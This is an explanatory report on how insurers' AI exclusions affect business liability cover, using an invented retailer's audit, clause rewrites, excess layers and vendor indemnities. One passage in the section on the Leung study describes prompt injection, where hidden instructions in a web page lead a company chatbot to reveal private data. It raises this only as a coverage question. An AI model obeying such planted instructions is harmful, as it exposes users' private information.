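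AI inside purchased software is the easiest kind to miss, because a vendor may add it in an update and staff may not notice it or think of it as AI. The business can ask each vendor what its product does with AI, and whether it creates content or only scores and sorts. That distinction will matter if an exclusion applies only to generative AI. The business needs to list these tools even though somebody else built them. In its guide for risk managers, Chubb warns that a company may have to answer for harmful output even when the vendor contributed to the failure, because the company authorised the system and relied on it.

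Jones Day doesn't define incidental and core use. A workable test is that a use is core if the business depends on AI for its products or important decisions, and incidental if a person could easily do the same task without it. An architect's AI design tool would be core, and the spelling suggestions in the architect's email would be incidental.

Neither the ISO forms nor Berkley's exclusion distinguishes incidental uses of AI from core ones, so calling a use incidental does not protect it. Crawford gives the example of an email program that suggests a reply with a crucial typo. The sender would normally be at fault for not proofreading, but a broad AI exclusion could still defeat the claim. Bennett and Corson worry that an insurer could deny a malpractice claim merely because the firm had used AI for its marketing. The distinction is mainly useful in negotiation. A business can ask its insurer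 to leave incidental uses out of the exclusion and look for other protection for core uses.

In the third step, the business considers who might sue over each use and what harm they would allege. One tool can lead to several kinds of claim, and each kind needs its own entry. It also helps to estimate how often the same error could occur, because a chatbot that misstates a returns policy might mislead thousands of customers before anyone notices, compared with a few for an employee who makes the same mistake.

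To find the right policy, the business has to collect all of its policies, including umbrella, excess and older occurrence policies. Jones Day's earlier commentary, *Anticipating Artificial Insurer Defenses*, adds other companies' policies that name the business as an "additional insured". *The Single Most Consequential Coverage Issue Facing Financial Institution Boards in 2026*, an article by the insurance broker LION Specialty, recommends checking each policy line by line against six categories of AI exposure before renewal.

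Even professionals will sometimes be unsure whether a policy covers a loss involving AI. Chubb has given brokers questions to raise with clients, including whether technology E&O, professional indemnity or general liability insurance covers a customer's loss caused by AI output, and whether exclusions apply if AI is only part of the cause. A business can ask its insurer both questions before renewal and request written answers.

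The last step includes definitions and clauses that don't mention AI. Jones Day's earlier commentary notes that a D&O policy may have an exclusion for electronic data or cyber events that could also affect an AI claim. Some cyber policies require the insurer's consent before the business pays to investigate an incident. According to Crawford, an insurer might argue that a professional who relied on unchecked AI output never provided a "professional service", and that an E&O policy therefore doesn't cover the claim, even if the policy has no AI exclusion.

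### Claims that fall between policies

Steps three and four are separate because the same facts can fall under different insurance policies. Fenwick points out that cover usually follows the legal nature of a claim, so cover depends on how the plaintiff pleads the claim.

The same misuse of an AI tool can lead to claims under different policies. Suppose employees at an accounting firm paste clients' tax records into a public AI tool, and the records leak. A client's suit for breach of privacy belongs under the cyber policy, while another client's suit over careless professional service would probably fall under E&O. If the firm has outside investors and they allege that its directors concealed poor controls, that claim may fall under D&O.

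Fenwick calls this "classification risk". The business cannot remove it, because the plaintiff decides what to allege. It can only check the policies that the likely allegations would involve.

An AI exclusion in one policy can leave a claim uncovered even when the business has other policies that seem relevant. Fenwick calls this "gap risk" and describes exclusions that "stack" across policies. For example, a gym's AI coaching app might tell a member with a back injury to lift a heavy weight, and the member might be hurt and sue. The gym's CGL policy covers bodily injury, but CG 40 47 excludes injury arising out of generative AI. Its E&O policy may cover bad advice, but E&O and cyber policies often exclude bodily injury. All three insurers could therefore deny the claim.

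The gap in coverage appeared only when the CGL insurer added the AI exclusion. The E&O policy had probably excluded bodily injury for years, which caused no trouble while the CGL policy covered the same injury. A business that audited its policies only for new AI clauses would find the CGL exclusion but might miss the one in the E&O policy. Fenwick therefore recommends checking how the exclusions in different policies interact.

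Gaps can also arise when policies renew at different times. If the gym's CGL policy renews in January and its E&O policy in July, the E&O insurer may add an AI exclusion after the gym has finished its audit. The gym would need to recheck the audit results at each renewal.

### The Geneva Association's matrix

In October 2025 the Geneva Association published a matrix showing whether cover for 14 AI risks is available, limited or excluded under eight types of policy. The risks range from defamation and discrimination to product recalls and autonomous weapons. Of the 112 combinations of risk and policy, CSIS counted 13 where cover is available, 9 where it is limited and 90 where it is excluded.

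According to CSIS, product liability and general liability insurance cover bodily injury and damage to tangible property, standalone cyber insurance covers privacy breaches, and employment insurance covers hiring discrimination. Only specialist intellectual property insurance covers patent infringement. For some risks, none of the eight policy types offers cover.

The matrix that CSIS presents as a picture of insurers' retreat from AI is too old to show that. Aon drew up the original more than two years before the ISO forms took effect, for a fact sheet hosted by the FDF (2023), a British food and drink trade body. The Geneva Association kept Aon's 14 risks, eight policy types and three categories. Aon described the entries as common "starting points" that vary from one customer to another, and its full label for the last category was "Excluded, unless customized contingent liability added".

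The 90 excluded cells, about 80% of the total, also make coverage look worse than it is, because no single policy is meant to cover every risk. Businesses don't buy employment insurance to cover patent infringement, for example. If exactly one type of policy fully covered each of the 14 risks, a business with all eight policies would have no gaps, yet 98 of the 112 cells, or 87.5%, would still be marked "excluded".

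The matrix is more useful when read one row at a time. If a risk has only one available cell, only one type of policy may cover it, and an AI exclusion in that policy could leave the business with no cover for that risk. Discrimination seems close to this, since CSIS mentions only employment cover for it. A business could use the rows as a checklist and replace Aon's general entries with the terms of its own policies.

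*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) is a newer and more detailed comparison. It compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items: 14 AI-specific products or endorsements, six ordinary types of policy and six kinds of AI exclusion. Three people independently classified each combination as expressly covered, unclear, excluded or not publicly addressed. The paper found that ordinary policies may still cover AI losses without mentioning AI, where AI was only the means of causing the loss and not its legal cause.

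Their "unclear" category includes disputes that an audit might otherwise overlook. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI system then follows. If a company's chatbot reveals private data as a result, the company's cyber insurer might question whether the attacker gained the "unauthorized access to a Computer System" that the policy requires, since the chatbot was already allowed to read the page.

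Leung and colleagues relied on public materials, including marketing, and counted a risk as covered if an insurer named it on a product page. They acknowledge that this gives an upper limit on cover, and that requiring stricter evidence would have produced far fewer covered entries. A business can use their comparison to decide which products to ask about, but it still has to read the policies.

### An audit for an invented retailer

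A chain of 30 home-improvement shops, for example, might use a vendor's chatbot, built on a large language model, to answer customers' questions on its website. Its recruitment software might rank job applicants, with managers interviewing only those near the top. Its marketing staff might write advertisements and product descriptions with a generative AI tool.

At renewal, the insurers offer the retailer a CGL policy with CG 40 47 and an EPLI policy with an absolute AI exclusion. Its cyber policy doesn't mention AI. The retailer marks the chatbot and the hiring screen as core uses because it relies on them to serve customers and make decisions. It marks the advertising tool as incidental because staff check the text and could write it themselves.

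| AI use | Possible claim | Policy to check | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Customer demands a discount that the chatbot invented | Probably none | No cover, with or without the AI exclusions |
| Chatbot | Customer is hurt after following its safety advice | CGL, Coverage A | CG 40 47 probably removes cover |
| Chatbot | It reveals another customer's address | Cyber | Probably covered |
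| Hiring screen | Rejected applicants allege age discrimination | EPLI | Absolute exclusion probably removes cover |
| Advertising tool | Rival sues over a false statement about its products | CGL, Coverage B | CG 40 47 probably removes cover |
| Advertising tool | Ladder collapses under a weight that its description wrongly allowed | CGL, Coverage A | CG 40 47 probably removes cover, unless the ladder was also faulty |

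The invented discount resembles the Air Canada case, in which the airline had to honour an offer that its chatbot made up. The retailer's CGL policy would not normally pay, because the customer has lost only money. Honigman argues that technology E&O insurance probably would not pay either, because it covers companies that provide technology services, while the retailer only uses someone else's technology to sell its goods. Jones Day does include technology E&O among the AI insurance products that businesses may consider, so the retailer should ask whether a policy would cover its chatbot before buying one.

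A retailer could afford to honour one discount that its chatbot offered by mistake. The bigger risk is that the chatbot repeats the offer to thousands of customers. The retailer can reduce that risk without insurance by having the chatbot quote prices only from its sales database.

The safety advice is more serious. If the chatbot tells a customer that two cleaning products are safe to mix and the fumes injure the customer, the retailer faces a bodily injury claim arising from generative AI. Its cyber policy is unlikely to cover the claim, since such policies usually exclude bodily injury. The retailer might have the chatbot refer customers to the product label instead of answering any safety questions.

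The retailer would negotiate over the hiring screen first. Applicants have already brought a class action over this kind of software, *Mobley v. Workday*, which Pillsbury cites in Policyholder Pulse as an example of AI litigation. The absolute exclusion probably applies to such claims whether or not the ranking software is generative. An exclusion limited to generative AI might not apply, but that could depend on whether the software uses a language model, and the retailer may have to ask its vendor.

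The result could also depend on what the applicants allege. If they blame only the ranking software, the insurer has a strong argument for applying the exclusion. If they also allege that a manager told staff to avoid older workers, the retailer has a better argument that the insurer must defend the suit.

The retailer's audit has to cover incidental uses of AI as well as core ones. The retailer marked its advertising tool as incidental, but nearly all its advertisements now contain AI-written text, so CG 40 47 could affect much of the cover it used to have for advertising claims. If the insurer refused to drop the exclusion altogether, the retailer could ask for CG 40 48 instead. That form would have removed cover for the rival's claim but not for the injury claims.

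### What insurers ask, and the danger of a wrong answer

The same list of AI uses helps the business fill in its insurance applications. Insurers are starting to collect the information about customers' AI use that they lacked in mid-2025. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. Bennett and Corson expect renewal questions to become more detailed as insurers try to learn how much a company's business depends on AI. LION Specialty tells financial institutions that they may face narrower terms or higher retentions in 2026 if they lack documented AI governance. As a broker, LION benefits when clients seek help with this, but the reports about Beazley are consistent with its warning.

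Governance here means the rules and checks a company applies to its AI, such as who approves a new tool and whether a person reviews its output. The Geneva Association suggests that insurers could go beyond asking about governance and require model audits, outside certification, incident reports or limits on use in their policy terms.

A wrong answer on the application can leave the business with less cover than an AI exclusion would. If a false statement in the application mattered to the insurer's decision, the insurer may seek rescission, which cancels the policy as if it had never existed. The insurer normally returns the premium, but the business loses cover for every claim under that policy, including those with no connection to AI. Some states may allow rescission for an innocent mistake if it was important, while others require more, such as an intent to deceive.

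The retailer could easily make such a mistake. Suppose its EPLI application asks whether it uses AI in employment decisions. The finance director answers no, because nobody has told her that the recruitment software ranks applicants. A year later, a worker sues over sexual harassment by a manager. While investigating, the insurer learns about the software and argues that it would have charged more, or refused the policy, if it had known. The retailer risks losing its cover for the claim, even though the harassment had nothing to do with AI.

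Businesses can also get into trouble by overstating their controls. The retailer might write that a person reviews all AI output, which is roughly true of its advertising but not of a chatbot that replies to customers instantly. Pillsbury's lawyers warn in Policyholder Pulse that statements about AI capabilities, governance and controls may attract scrutiny when a company applies for insurance and in later coverage disputes.

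The insurer's questions may be vague. If a form asks "Do you use AI?" without defining AI, it may be unclear whether a spam filter counts or only a chatbot. The business can ask the insurer what the question covers, attach its list of uses, and state the date on which the list was accurate. It should keep a copy of everything it sends. If the form asks about vendors' tools, the business can say which vendors have confirmed their AI use and which have not replied, instead of guessing.

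Answering candidly also carries a risk, because an insurer that learns about the hiring screen may charge more or insist on an exclusion. But the retailer would know that before renewal, while it could still negotiate or approach another insurer. If the retailer hid the software and the insurer found out after a lawsuit, it would be too late to do either.

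## Negotiating an exclusion at renewal

Once a business knows which of its AI uses an exclusion would affect, it can ask the insurer to remove or narrow the clause. In *Policyholder Playbook Episode 53* (2026), published on 16 March, Haynes Boone tells risk managers that AI exclusions are negotiable like other policy terms. But no public source seems to document a business that got an AI exclusion removed or narrowed in 2026. Renewal terms are private, so successes could easily go unreported. The evidence about what insurers will accept comes mostly from lawyers and brokers, who are paid to help with these negotiations.

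### Removal, or a narrower standard form

Jones Day, Haynes Boone, and Bennett and Corson recommend first asking the insurer to remove the exclusion. The policy would then cover an AI-related claim if it would have covered the same claim without AI. For the invented retailer, dropping CG 40 47 would restore cover for the injury claim from the customer who followed the chatbot's safety advice and for the rival's suit over advertising. It would not help with the discount the chatbot made up, because the CGL policy never covered that kind of loss.

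An insurer that agrees to remove an AI exclusion can propose it again at the next renewal. Removing the exclusion also leaves any narrower definitions elsewhere in the policy unchanged, so the business still has to compare the whole renewal offer with the expiring policy.

If the insurer insists on an exclusion, the business can ask for CG 40 48 in place of CG 40 47. CG 40 48 restores Coverage A in full but still excludes AI-related advertising injuries, so the swap would suit a builder much better than a marketing agency. None of the three ISO forms excludes AI claims under Coverage A alone, so an agency that wanted to keep Coverage B intact would need custom wording. A business with separate products cover has no milder standard form to request, because CG 35 08 is the only one of the three that applies to that cover.

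### A tighter link between the AI and the claim

A business can also accept an exclusion but ask that it apply only when AI was central to the claim. Jones Day suggests deleting the phrases "arising out of" and "in any way involving", which it considers vague. Haynes Boone proposes replacing such wording with "for", so that the exclusion would apply only to a claim *for* the negligent use of AI.

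The change matters most to firms that produce written work, such as consultants and publishers, because somebody has probably used generative AI at some stage of the work. Suppose a client sues an accountant for missing a filing deadline, and the accountant had used a chatbot to draft the engagement letter. The claim might "involve" AI, but it is not for the use of AI, so the narrower wording would restore cover. If the client sued because the accountant had relied on a tax ruling that the chatbot invented, the exclusion would probably still apply.

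Insurers can reasonably object that an exclusion using "for" might hardly ever apply, because people usually sue for an injury, a false statement or bad advice rather than for the use of AI. "Caused by" is a possible compromise. It would restore cover for the missed deadline and still exclude the invented ruling. It would not settle cases with several causes, such as the parking deck that cracked because of both an AI estimate and poor workmanship.

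### Carve-backs

A carve-back undoes only part of the AI exclusion, so the policy's other exclusions still apply. Jones Day lists six carve-backs that a business can request.

| Carve-back | Cover it can restore | What the AI exclusion still removes |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental use | Claims in which AI played a minor part, such as a typo in a suggested email reply | Claims over AI that the business relies on for its products or important decisions |
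| Negligence | Claims that the business was careless in choosing, using or checking AI | Claims that allege intent or need no proof of carelessness, such as some product liability claims |
| Vicarious liability | Claims that hold the business responsible for another party's use of AI, such as an employee's | Claims over the business's own decisions, such as choosing an unsuitable tool |
| Bodily injury | Claims by people physically hurt, such as the retailer's customer | Claims for property damage, advertising injury or financial loss |
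| Property damage | Claims for damaged property, such as the cars under the parking deck | Claims for bodily injury, advertising injury or financial loss |
| Security failures | Claims over data stolen through a weakness in an AI system | Claims over AI output that was simply wrong |

The negligence carve-back may be the hardest to get because it would restore the most cover in many policies. Most injury and malpractice suits allege negligence, so an exclusion that didn't apply to those suits would remove little cover.

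The value of the other carve-backs depends on the policy. In a CGL policy with CG 40 47, carve-backs for bodily injury and property damage would together have much the same effect as switching to CG 40 48. In a D&O or E&O policy, the same carve-backs would probably restore very little coverage, because those policies often exclude physical injury anyway. The gym whose coaching app injured a member would need the bodily injury carve-back in its CGL policy. A carve-back for security failures is more useful in a cyber or technology E&O policy, since many CGL policies already exclude data breaches.

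Vicarious liability is responsibility for another party's wrongdoing, such as an employer's responsibility for its staff. An AI agent is neither a person nor a company, so a court might not treat a business's responsibility for the agent's actions as vicarious. A business that wants this carve-back to cover AI agents should ask the insurer to name them in the wording.

"Incidental" also needs a definition, or the business and the insurer will argue about it after a loss. In its audit, the retailer marked its advertising tool as incidental, but the insurer could point out that the tool writes nearly all of the retailer's advertisements. In the policy, a description of incidental uses, such as "drafting text that an employee reviews", would probably last longer than a list of named products, which would soon be out of date.

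### What counts as AI, and as using it

Jones Day also recommends negotiating clear definitions of "AI", "generative AI" and "use".

Replacing "AI" with "generative AI" in an absolute exclusion such as Berkley's would restore cover for claims over older prediction software, including the lender's 2012 scoring model. Claims over chatbots and AI-written text would still be excluded.

ISO's exclusions apply only to generative AI, but the business could ask the insurer to narrow the definition further, either by deleting the words "or responses" or by stating that software that only scores, ranks or classifies is not generative AI. Either change would help with a claim if a forklift's vision system failed to detect a pedestrian.

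Cover for hiring software is harder to negotiate because ISO's definition of generative AI depends on what a model can do. A language model meets the definition even if the business uses it only to sort job applications. Restoring cover for that use would require a definition based on what the software was doing when the loss occurred. The insurer would still exclude claims over text or images that the software produced.

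The business can ask the insurer to define "use" as only the business's own use of AI. That would help the accountant who accepted a bank statement that a client had forged with AI, but not if the accountant's own staff had used AI to produce the false document.

Even "use by the insured" may be broader than it sounds. Liability policies often treat employees as insureds while they are working, so the phrase could apply to an employee who used a chatbot against company rules. It could also apply to an AI feature that a vendor switched on in an update. The business could ask to limit "use" to tools it knowingly adopted, but an insurer might object that this rewards a company for not checking what its staff do.

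### One clause, rewritten twice

The clauses below are invented for illustration. Suppose the retailer's CGL insurer had offered its own broad exclusion instead of CG 40 47. The retailer's AI tool writes an advertisement falsely saying that a rival's deck stain contains a banned solvent. A marketing employee reads, believes and approves it. The rival sues for disparagement, which Coverage B normally covers.

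The insurer's original clause is:

> This insurance does not apply to any claim based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving the actual or alleged use of artificial intelligence by any person or entity.

This would almost certainly exclude the rival's claim, and the insurer would not have to pay for the retailer's defence. It might even exclude the claim if an employee had written the false sentence and the AI tool had only arranged the page.

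In the first rewrite, the retailer tightens the link, limits the exclusion to generative AI and removes other people's use:

> This insurance does not apply to any claim for the insured's use of generative artificial intelligence.

The retailer now has a good argument for cover. The claim is for disparagement, and the rival would have had the same claim if a copywriter had made up the solvent. But if the rival accuses the retailer of publishing AI text without checking the facts, the insurer could argue that the claim is for the use of AI. The result may depend on how the rival's lawyers draft the complaint. If they don't know that AI wrote the advertisement, and so never mention it, the retailer should at least get a defence.

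In the second rewrite, the retailer adds definitions and a carve-back:

> This insurance does not apply to any claim for the insured's use of generative artificial intelligence. "Generative artificial intelligence" means software that creates new text, images, audio, video or code, and only while it is doing so. "Use" means sending or publishing that content to others. This exclusion does not apply to an advertisement that an employee of the insured read and approved before publication, even if the employee failed to notice an error.

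The AI exclusion would no longer bar coverage for the rival's claim if the retailer could show that an employee approved the advertisement. In many states the policyholder has to prove that an exception to an exclusion applies, so the retailer should keep a record of each approval. The claim would still be subject to the usual CGL exclusion for statements the business knew were false.

The retailer would have less protection if its chatbot told a customer the same thing about the stain. Nobody approves the chatbot's replies, so the carve-back would not apply, and the retailer would again have to argue about the word "for".

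### What gives a buyer leverage

According to Haynes Boone's April article, a policyholder's chances of negotiating a change to an exclusion depend partly on how well it and its broker know the underwriter, how important the account is to the insurer, and how aggressive the requested change is. A manufacturer that buys several policies from one insurer has more leverage than a café with one small policy, because it can threaten to move all of them. The insurer may also spend more on a lawyer's review of custom wording for the café than it earns from the café in a year.

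A business such as a café can still compare offers. Competition seems to have favoured buyers in 2026, at least outside general liability. Lerner's April article, *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, quoted John Farley of the broker Gallagher as saying that a few insurers were starting to adopt the ISO exclusions. Greg Eskins of Marsh said insurers had been restrained about adding AI wording of any kind. Kara Higginbotham of the insurer Zurich thought that most policies did not need new wording to deal with AI.

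Gallagher executives said D&O insurers were taking a wait-and-see approach (Snape, *Are AI exclusions in D&O becoming inevitable?*). In September, Rosanes (2026) described the market as split on AI cover, with no clear standard (*Most carriers are silent on AI*). A buyer facing a broad exclusion therefore had some chance of finding an insurer without one.

Most of the people Lerner quoted work in cyber or professional liability insurance, so their comments may be less accurate for the CGL market. An insurer whose policy doesn't mention AI this year may add an exclusion next year. Changing insurers has other drawbacks, especially with claims-made policies, where the new insurer may refuse to cover mistakes made before the policy began.

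Evidence of AI controls may help a business of any size. Jeff Kulikowski of the insurer Westfield Specialty told Lerner that his underwriters used to ask whether and how a customer used AI. They now ask which models the customer uses, how it decided to adopt them, and how it checks the results for accuracy. The retailer could answer with its list of AI uses, its records of who approved each advertisement, and evidence that its chatbot takes prices only from the sales database.

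Such evidence is more likely to win a specific carve-back than complete removal of the exclusion. An underwriter who sees that employees check every advertisement has a reason to cover those advertisements, but the checks give no reassurance about the hiring software. No public data show how much weight insurers give these controls when deciding on an exclusion.

A business can also offer to accept a larger retention (the part of each loss it pays itself) or pay a higher premium, which Alana McMullin suggested some insurers may prefer to an exclusion. The business should ask for prices with and without the exclusion to see what the cover costs.

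### When an insurer cannot simply rewrite the form

A state-licensed insurer may agree to a customer's proposed wording but be unable to use it in time for the renewal. *Form Filing Methods for Property/Casualty* (2024), a state-by-state chart from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, lists more than half of the states as generally requiring approval before an insurer uses a new commercial form. Georgia requires insurers to file a form 90 days before delivering it, and in North Carolina an insurer may have to wait 90 days if the regulator doesn't respond.

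The ISO exclusions are optional, so an insurer can usually leave one out without filing anything, unless its own filed rules require it for that type of customer. It can also switch to CG 40 48 if it has already filed that form in the state. But changing "arising out of" to "for", or adding a carve-back, creates new wording that may need to be filed. Removing the exclusion entirely, the biggest concession a small business can ask for, may therefore be the simplest for the insurer to process.

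Some states are more flexible about new wording. Missouri lets insurers use a commercial form first and file it within 10 days, and Indiana allows 30. South Dakota doesn't require insurers to file commercial forms. Since October 2024, Ohio has exempted a commercial endorsement that is unique and designed for one particular risk, which seems to fit a clause negotiated by a single business.

Other states make exceptions for large buyers. These laws identify sophisticated buyers by measures such as premium, sales, number of employees and whether they have a risk manager, according to *Commercial Lines Modernization* by NAMIC, a trade association for mutual insurers. Virginia exempts large commercial risks from filing, while Arkansas and Pennsylvania exempt them only from prior approval, according to NAIC.

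A buyer doesn't always have to be very large. In New York, according to the law's text on FindLaw, an insurer may qualify for an exemption if the risk produces more than $100,000 in annual premium. Until 30 June 2027, it may also qualify if the customer is a "large commercial insured" with a qualified risk manager. A company can meet that size test with 50 employees and more than $25,000 in annual commercial premiums. The risk manager may be an outside consultant but cannot work for the insurer. An insurer that uses a new form must send it to the regulator for information within three business days of first delivering the policy.

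A chain of 30 shops would probably meet New York's size test. A shop with five employees and a $4,000 policy would not.

The exemptions also give the insurer more freedom. The New Hampshire General Court's *Regulation of Forms and Rates for Property and Casualty Insurance* requires a bold-type warning that an exempt policy may differ significantly from a regulated one. The customer must sign an acknowledgment and certify each year that it qualifies. Regulators have rejected some overly broad AI exclusions, but an exempt buyer may not have that protection and has to check for overly broad wording itself.

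A business can also try surplus-lines insurers, which generally don't have to file custom wording. *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Justin Camara, who runs insurer CFC's US business, sees the limits of state regulation pushing more risk into that market. A business that moves there may get a better AI clause but usually loses the protection of the state guarantee fund. It may also have to try licensed insurers first. New Hampshire, for example, requires surplus-lines brokers to search them diligently, even for large commercial buyers.

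### Matching the excess layers

A business that has negotiated a good clause in its CGL policy needs the same wording in its umbrella and excess policies, which companies often buy in several layers. Many excess policies "follow form", which means they adopt the terms of the policy underneath except where their own terms differ. If an excess policy has its own AI exclusion, that exclusion applies even when the policy underneath has better wording.

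Suppose the retailer has a $1 million CGL policy, a $5 million umbrella policy above it, and a $10 million excess policy above that. Its CGL insurer removes CG 40 47, and the excess policy has no AI exclusion, but the umbrella insurer adds one. A customer badly injured after following the chatbot's advice then wins $8 million.

The CGL insurer pays $1 million and the umbrella insurer pays nothing. The excess policy starts at $6 million, so it should pay the last $2 million, leaving the retailer to pay $5 million. But some excess policies pay only after the insurers below them have themselves paid their full limits. If the retailer's policy has that condition, the retailer's own $5 million may not count, and the excess insurer could also refuse to pay. The retailer would then owe $7 million, even though only one of its three policies has an AI exclusion.

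The same problem arises if the umbrella insurer accepts a carve-back that is slightly narrower than the one in the CGL policy. Insurers have filed many of their AI exclusions for umbrella and excess policies, so a business cannot assume that the upper layers will match the CGL policy. Fenwick warns about competing exclusions in different layers and recommends coordinating cover across policies, including with custom endorsements. The broker can send the agreed CGL wording to every insurer above and ask each to confirm in writing that it will use the same wording. It's safest to do this before accepting any quote.

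### Should insurers exclude AI broadly at all?

The negotiations are part of a wider disagreement in the insurance market. According to Saini, Marsh's chief executive John Doyle warned on an October 2026 earnings call that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer objected that, when existing risks take a new form, nobody can separate AI from the other causes of a loss. He said other AI risks reveal gaps in existing insurance, which the industry could fill by adapting its products. He was open to the possibility that some AI risks were completely new, but was not certain that any were.

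The main counterargument came from Joe Lam of Verisk, who told Insurance Journal in July that an insurer may turn a customer away if it isn't willing to accept the risk for the premium it collects. On this view, a business that refuses any AI exclusion could end up with no policy.

Studer's argument is strong against wording such as "in any way involving", because AI will soon play some part in most business losses. It is weaker against an exclusion for a specific risk that insurers cannot price, such as one faulty model causing thousands of similar injuries. Lyons accepts that insurers are responding rationally to real uncertainty, but expects the new exclusions to cause disputes over what they cover.

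Lam's argument doesn't show that the exclusion has to be as broad as CG 40 47. An underwriter worried about the retailer's chatbot could exclude the chatbot and still cover the advertisements. Neither side has published figures on how often insurers turn customers away because they cannot exclude AI. To find out what its own insurer would do, the retailer can ask which AI use worries the underwriter most and offer to accept an exclusion for that use alone.

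## Shifting AI risk to vendors by contract

If an insurer won't drop or narrow its AI exclusion, a business can try to make its AI vendor pay for some of the claims the policy no longer covers. The vendor has to agree to this in the contract, and vendors promise little in their standard AI contracts. Without such an agreement, a business can be left with the claims even if it bought the AI from another company. Lathrop GPM warns that an exclusion may still apply when a business relies on a third party's AI, and injured customers will usually sue the business they dealt with.

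### How an indemnity works

An indemnity is a contractual promise by one party to cover losses or claims the other faces. Under a typical AI contract, if someone sues the business over what the AI did, the business passes the claim to the vendor, which hires lawyers and pays any judgment or settlement. The vendor doesn't normally pay for the business's own losses, such as sales missed while a chatbot is offline.

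The vendor has to pay only for the kinds of claims that the indemnity names. An indemnity for copyright claims, for example, does not cover a claim that the AI's text was false.

The party that pays for a claim usually controls its defence. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic chooses the lawyers, sets the strategy and negotiates any settlement for claims it has agreed to cover. The customer can reject a settlement that would make it admit wrongdoing or take on a continuing obligation. The customer must report the claim promptly and cooperate, and Anthropic can refuse to pay if the customer's failure to do so seriously harms the defence. Liability insurers also expect early notice and control of the defence, so a business should report a claim to its vendor and its insurer at the same time and tell each about the other.

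Most contracts cap the vendor's total liability, and a business needs to know whether the cap applies to the indemnity. It also needs to read the exceptions to the indemnity, many of which depend on what the customer does. For example, a vendor may owe nothing if the customer edited the AI's output or switched off a filter.

Even a generous indemnity depends on the vendor's ability to pay. A start-up with $500,000 in the bank can sign an unlimited indemnity, but a $3 million claim would bankrupt it. The business would still owe the full amount to the person who sued, because that person never agreed to collect from the vendor instead.

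### What the main vendors promise

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google offer to indemnify business customers against intellectual property claims, such as an author's claim that AI output copied a book. They also cap their general liability at about a year of fees.

| Vendor | Claims it will defend | What can remove the protection | General cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | IP claims over its services or their output | Ignoring safety features; changing the output; combining it with other companies' products; using beta services | 12 months' payments |
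| Anthropic | IP claims over paid use, training data or output | Changing the output; combining it with other technology; supplying the data that caused the claim | 12 months' fees |
| Microsoft | IP claims over the output of covered products | Disabling filters; lacking rights to the input; skipping required safeguards | 12 months' payments |
| Google Cloud | IP claims over training data or the output of listed services | Using a free version; using output after notice of an infringement claim; lacking rights to data used to customise a model | 12 months' fees |

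OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain its indemnity for output, and its main services agreement contains the cap. The OpenAI agreement of May 2025 had both the cap and an IP indemnity, and ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms, reports that the version dated 1 January 2026 kept them. Microsoft has a twelve-month cap in an online subscription agreement last updated in 2019. Google's conditions appear in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, and its cap is in Google Cloud's own terms of service.

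All four vendors exclude trademark claims over the use of output in trade. This matters a lot for AI-written advertising, because if the retailer's tool invents a product name that a rival already owns, the vendor can refuse to defend the trademark suit.

Honigman writes that most AI vendor agreements cap total liability, including indemnities, at twelve months of fees. But the agreements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft exempt their IP indemnities from the cap. A customer facing a $3 million copyright claim could therefore recover the full amount if it had met the indemnity's conditions. Honigman's description may fit smaller vendors better.

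Some vendors offer less than this, such as IPsoft, an automation company whose terms don't cover claims of IP infringement by AI output. Such exclusions affect businesses like the retailer, which bought its chatbot from a vendor that had built it on another company's language model. The model's developer makes its promises to the chatbot vendor, so the retailer gets only what its own contract with that vendor provides.

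Meeting the conditions can take work. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* require customers of services that let them set their own safety controls, such as Azure OpenAI, to instruct the model to avoid infringement, test their products for copied content and keep the results. Customers that generate open-ended text on Azure OpenAI must also run filters for protected text and for attempts to get the model to break its rules. A customer that later asks Microsoft to defend it against a claim must prove that it met all these requirements.

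Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, predicted that few customers would meet Microsoft's conditions. This prediction seems more likely to hold for a company that builds its own chatbot than for one whose staff use Copilot. Customers can't change Copilot's safety systems, so the extra safeguards don't apply to it.

The vendors promise much less about accuracy. Anthropic supplies output "as is" and disclaims any warranty that it is accurate. Its customers must decide whether a person should review the output, and must tell their own users to check factual statements before relying on them. OpenAI warranted in its May 2025 agreement that its services would broadly match their documentation, but not that the output would be accurate. Its current terms make customers responsible for what AI agents do on their behalf, including making purchases.

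### The claims these indemnities leave out

An indemnity for IP claims does not cover defamation, disparagement, discrimination, bodily injury or property damage. Nor does it cover most privacy claims or the cost of honouring a price that a chatbot made up. The vendors' standard indemnities would not cover any of the six claims in the fictional retailer's audit, because none is an IP claim.

These indemnities are a poor replacement for the cover that an AI exclusion removes. CGL policies usually cover injuries and disparagement but not patent infringement, and they cover copyright claims mainly when the copying was in an advertisement. The CG 40 47 exclusion removes all of that cover for generative AI, and the IP indemnity might restore the copyright cover.

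IP and copyright claims make up just over 23% of generative AI litigation, according to a study cited by Honigman that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re produced with Testudo and MIT. The mix of all lawsuits is only a rough guide to the claims one retailer might face, but it suggests that a business should not treat an IP indemnity as general protection.

Some contracts also require the customer to indemnify the vendor. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement made customers pay for claims related to their content or their own applications. A version for US federal agencies defines customer content as both input and output. If a customer's rival sued both the customer and OpenAI over a false advertisement, the customer might have to pay for OpenAI's defence as well as its own.

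Microsoft goes further for what it calls high-risk use, where a failure of its service could cause death, serious injury or physical damage. The customer must pay, without a cap, for any resulting claims against Microsoft, even those alleging negligence by Microsoft. If the retailer's chatbot ran on Microsoft's service and told customers which cleaning products were safe to mix, Microsoft might call this a high-risk use. Standard CGL policies cover some injury liability that a business takes on by contract, but CG 40 47 would probably exclude it here.

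ConductAtlas found that Google Cloud also extended its restrictions to AI agents in October 2026, including a ban on using them for high-risk activities.

### A $3 million claim under a $100,000 contract

Suppose the retailer pays $100,000 a year for the tool that wrote the false advertisement about a rival's deck stain, and the rival sues for disparagement. The retailer settles for $2.2 million after spending $800,000 on its defence, a total of $3 million. Its CGL insurer refuses to pay because the policy now includes the CG 40 47 exclusion.

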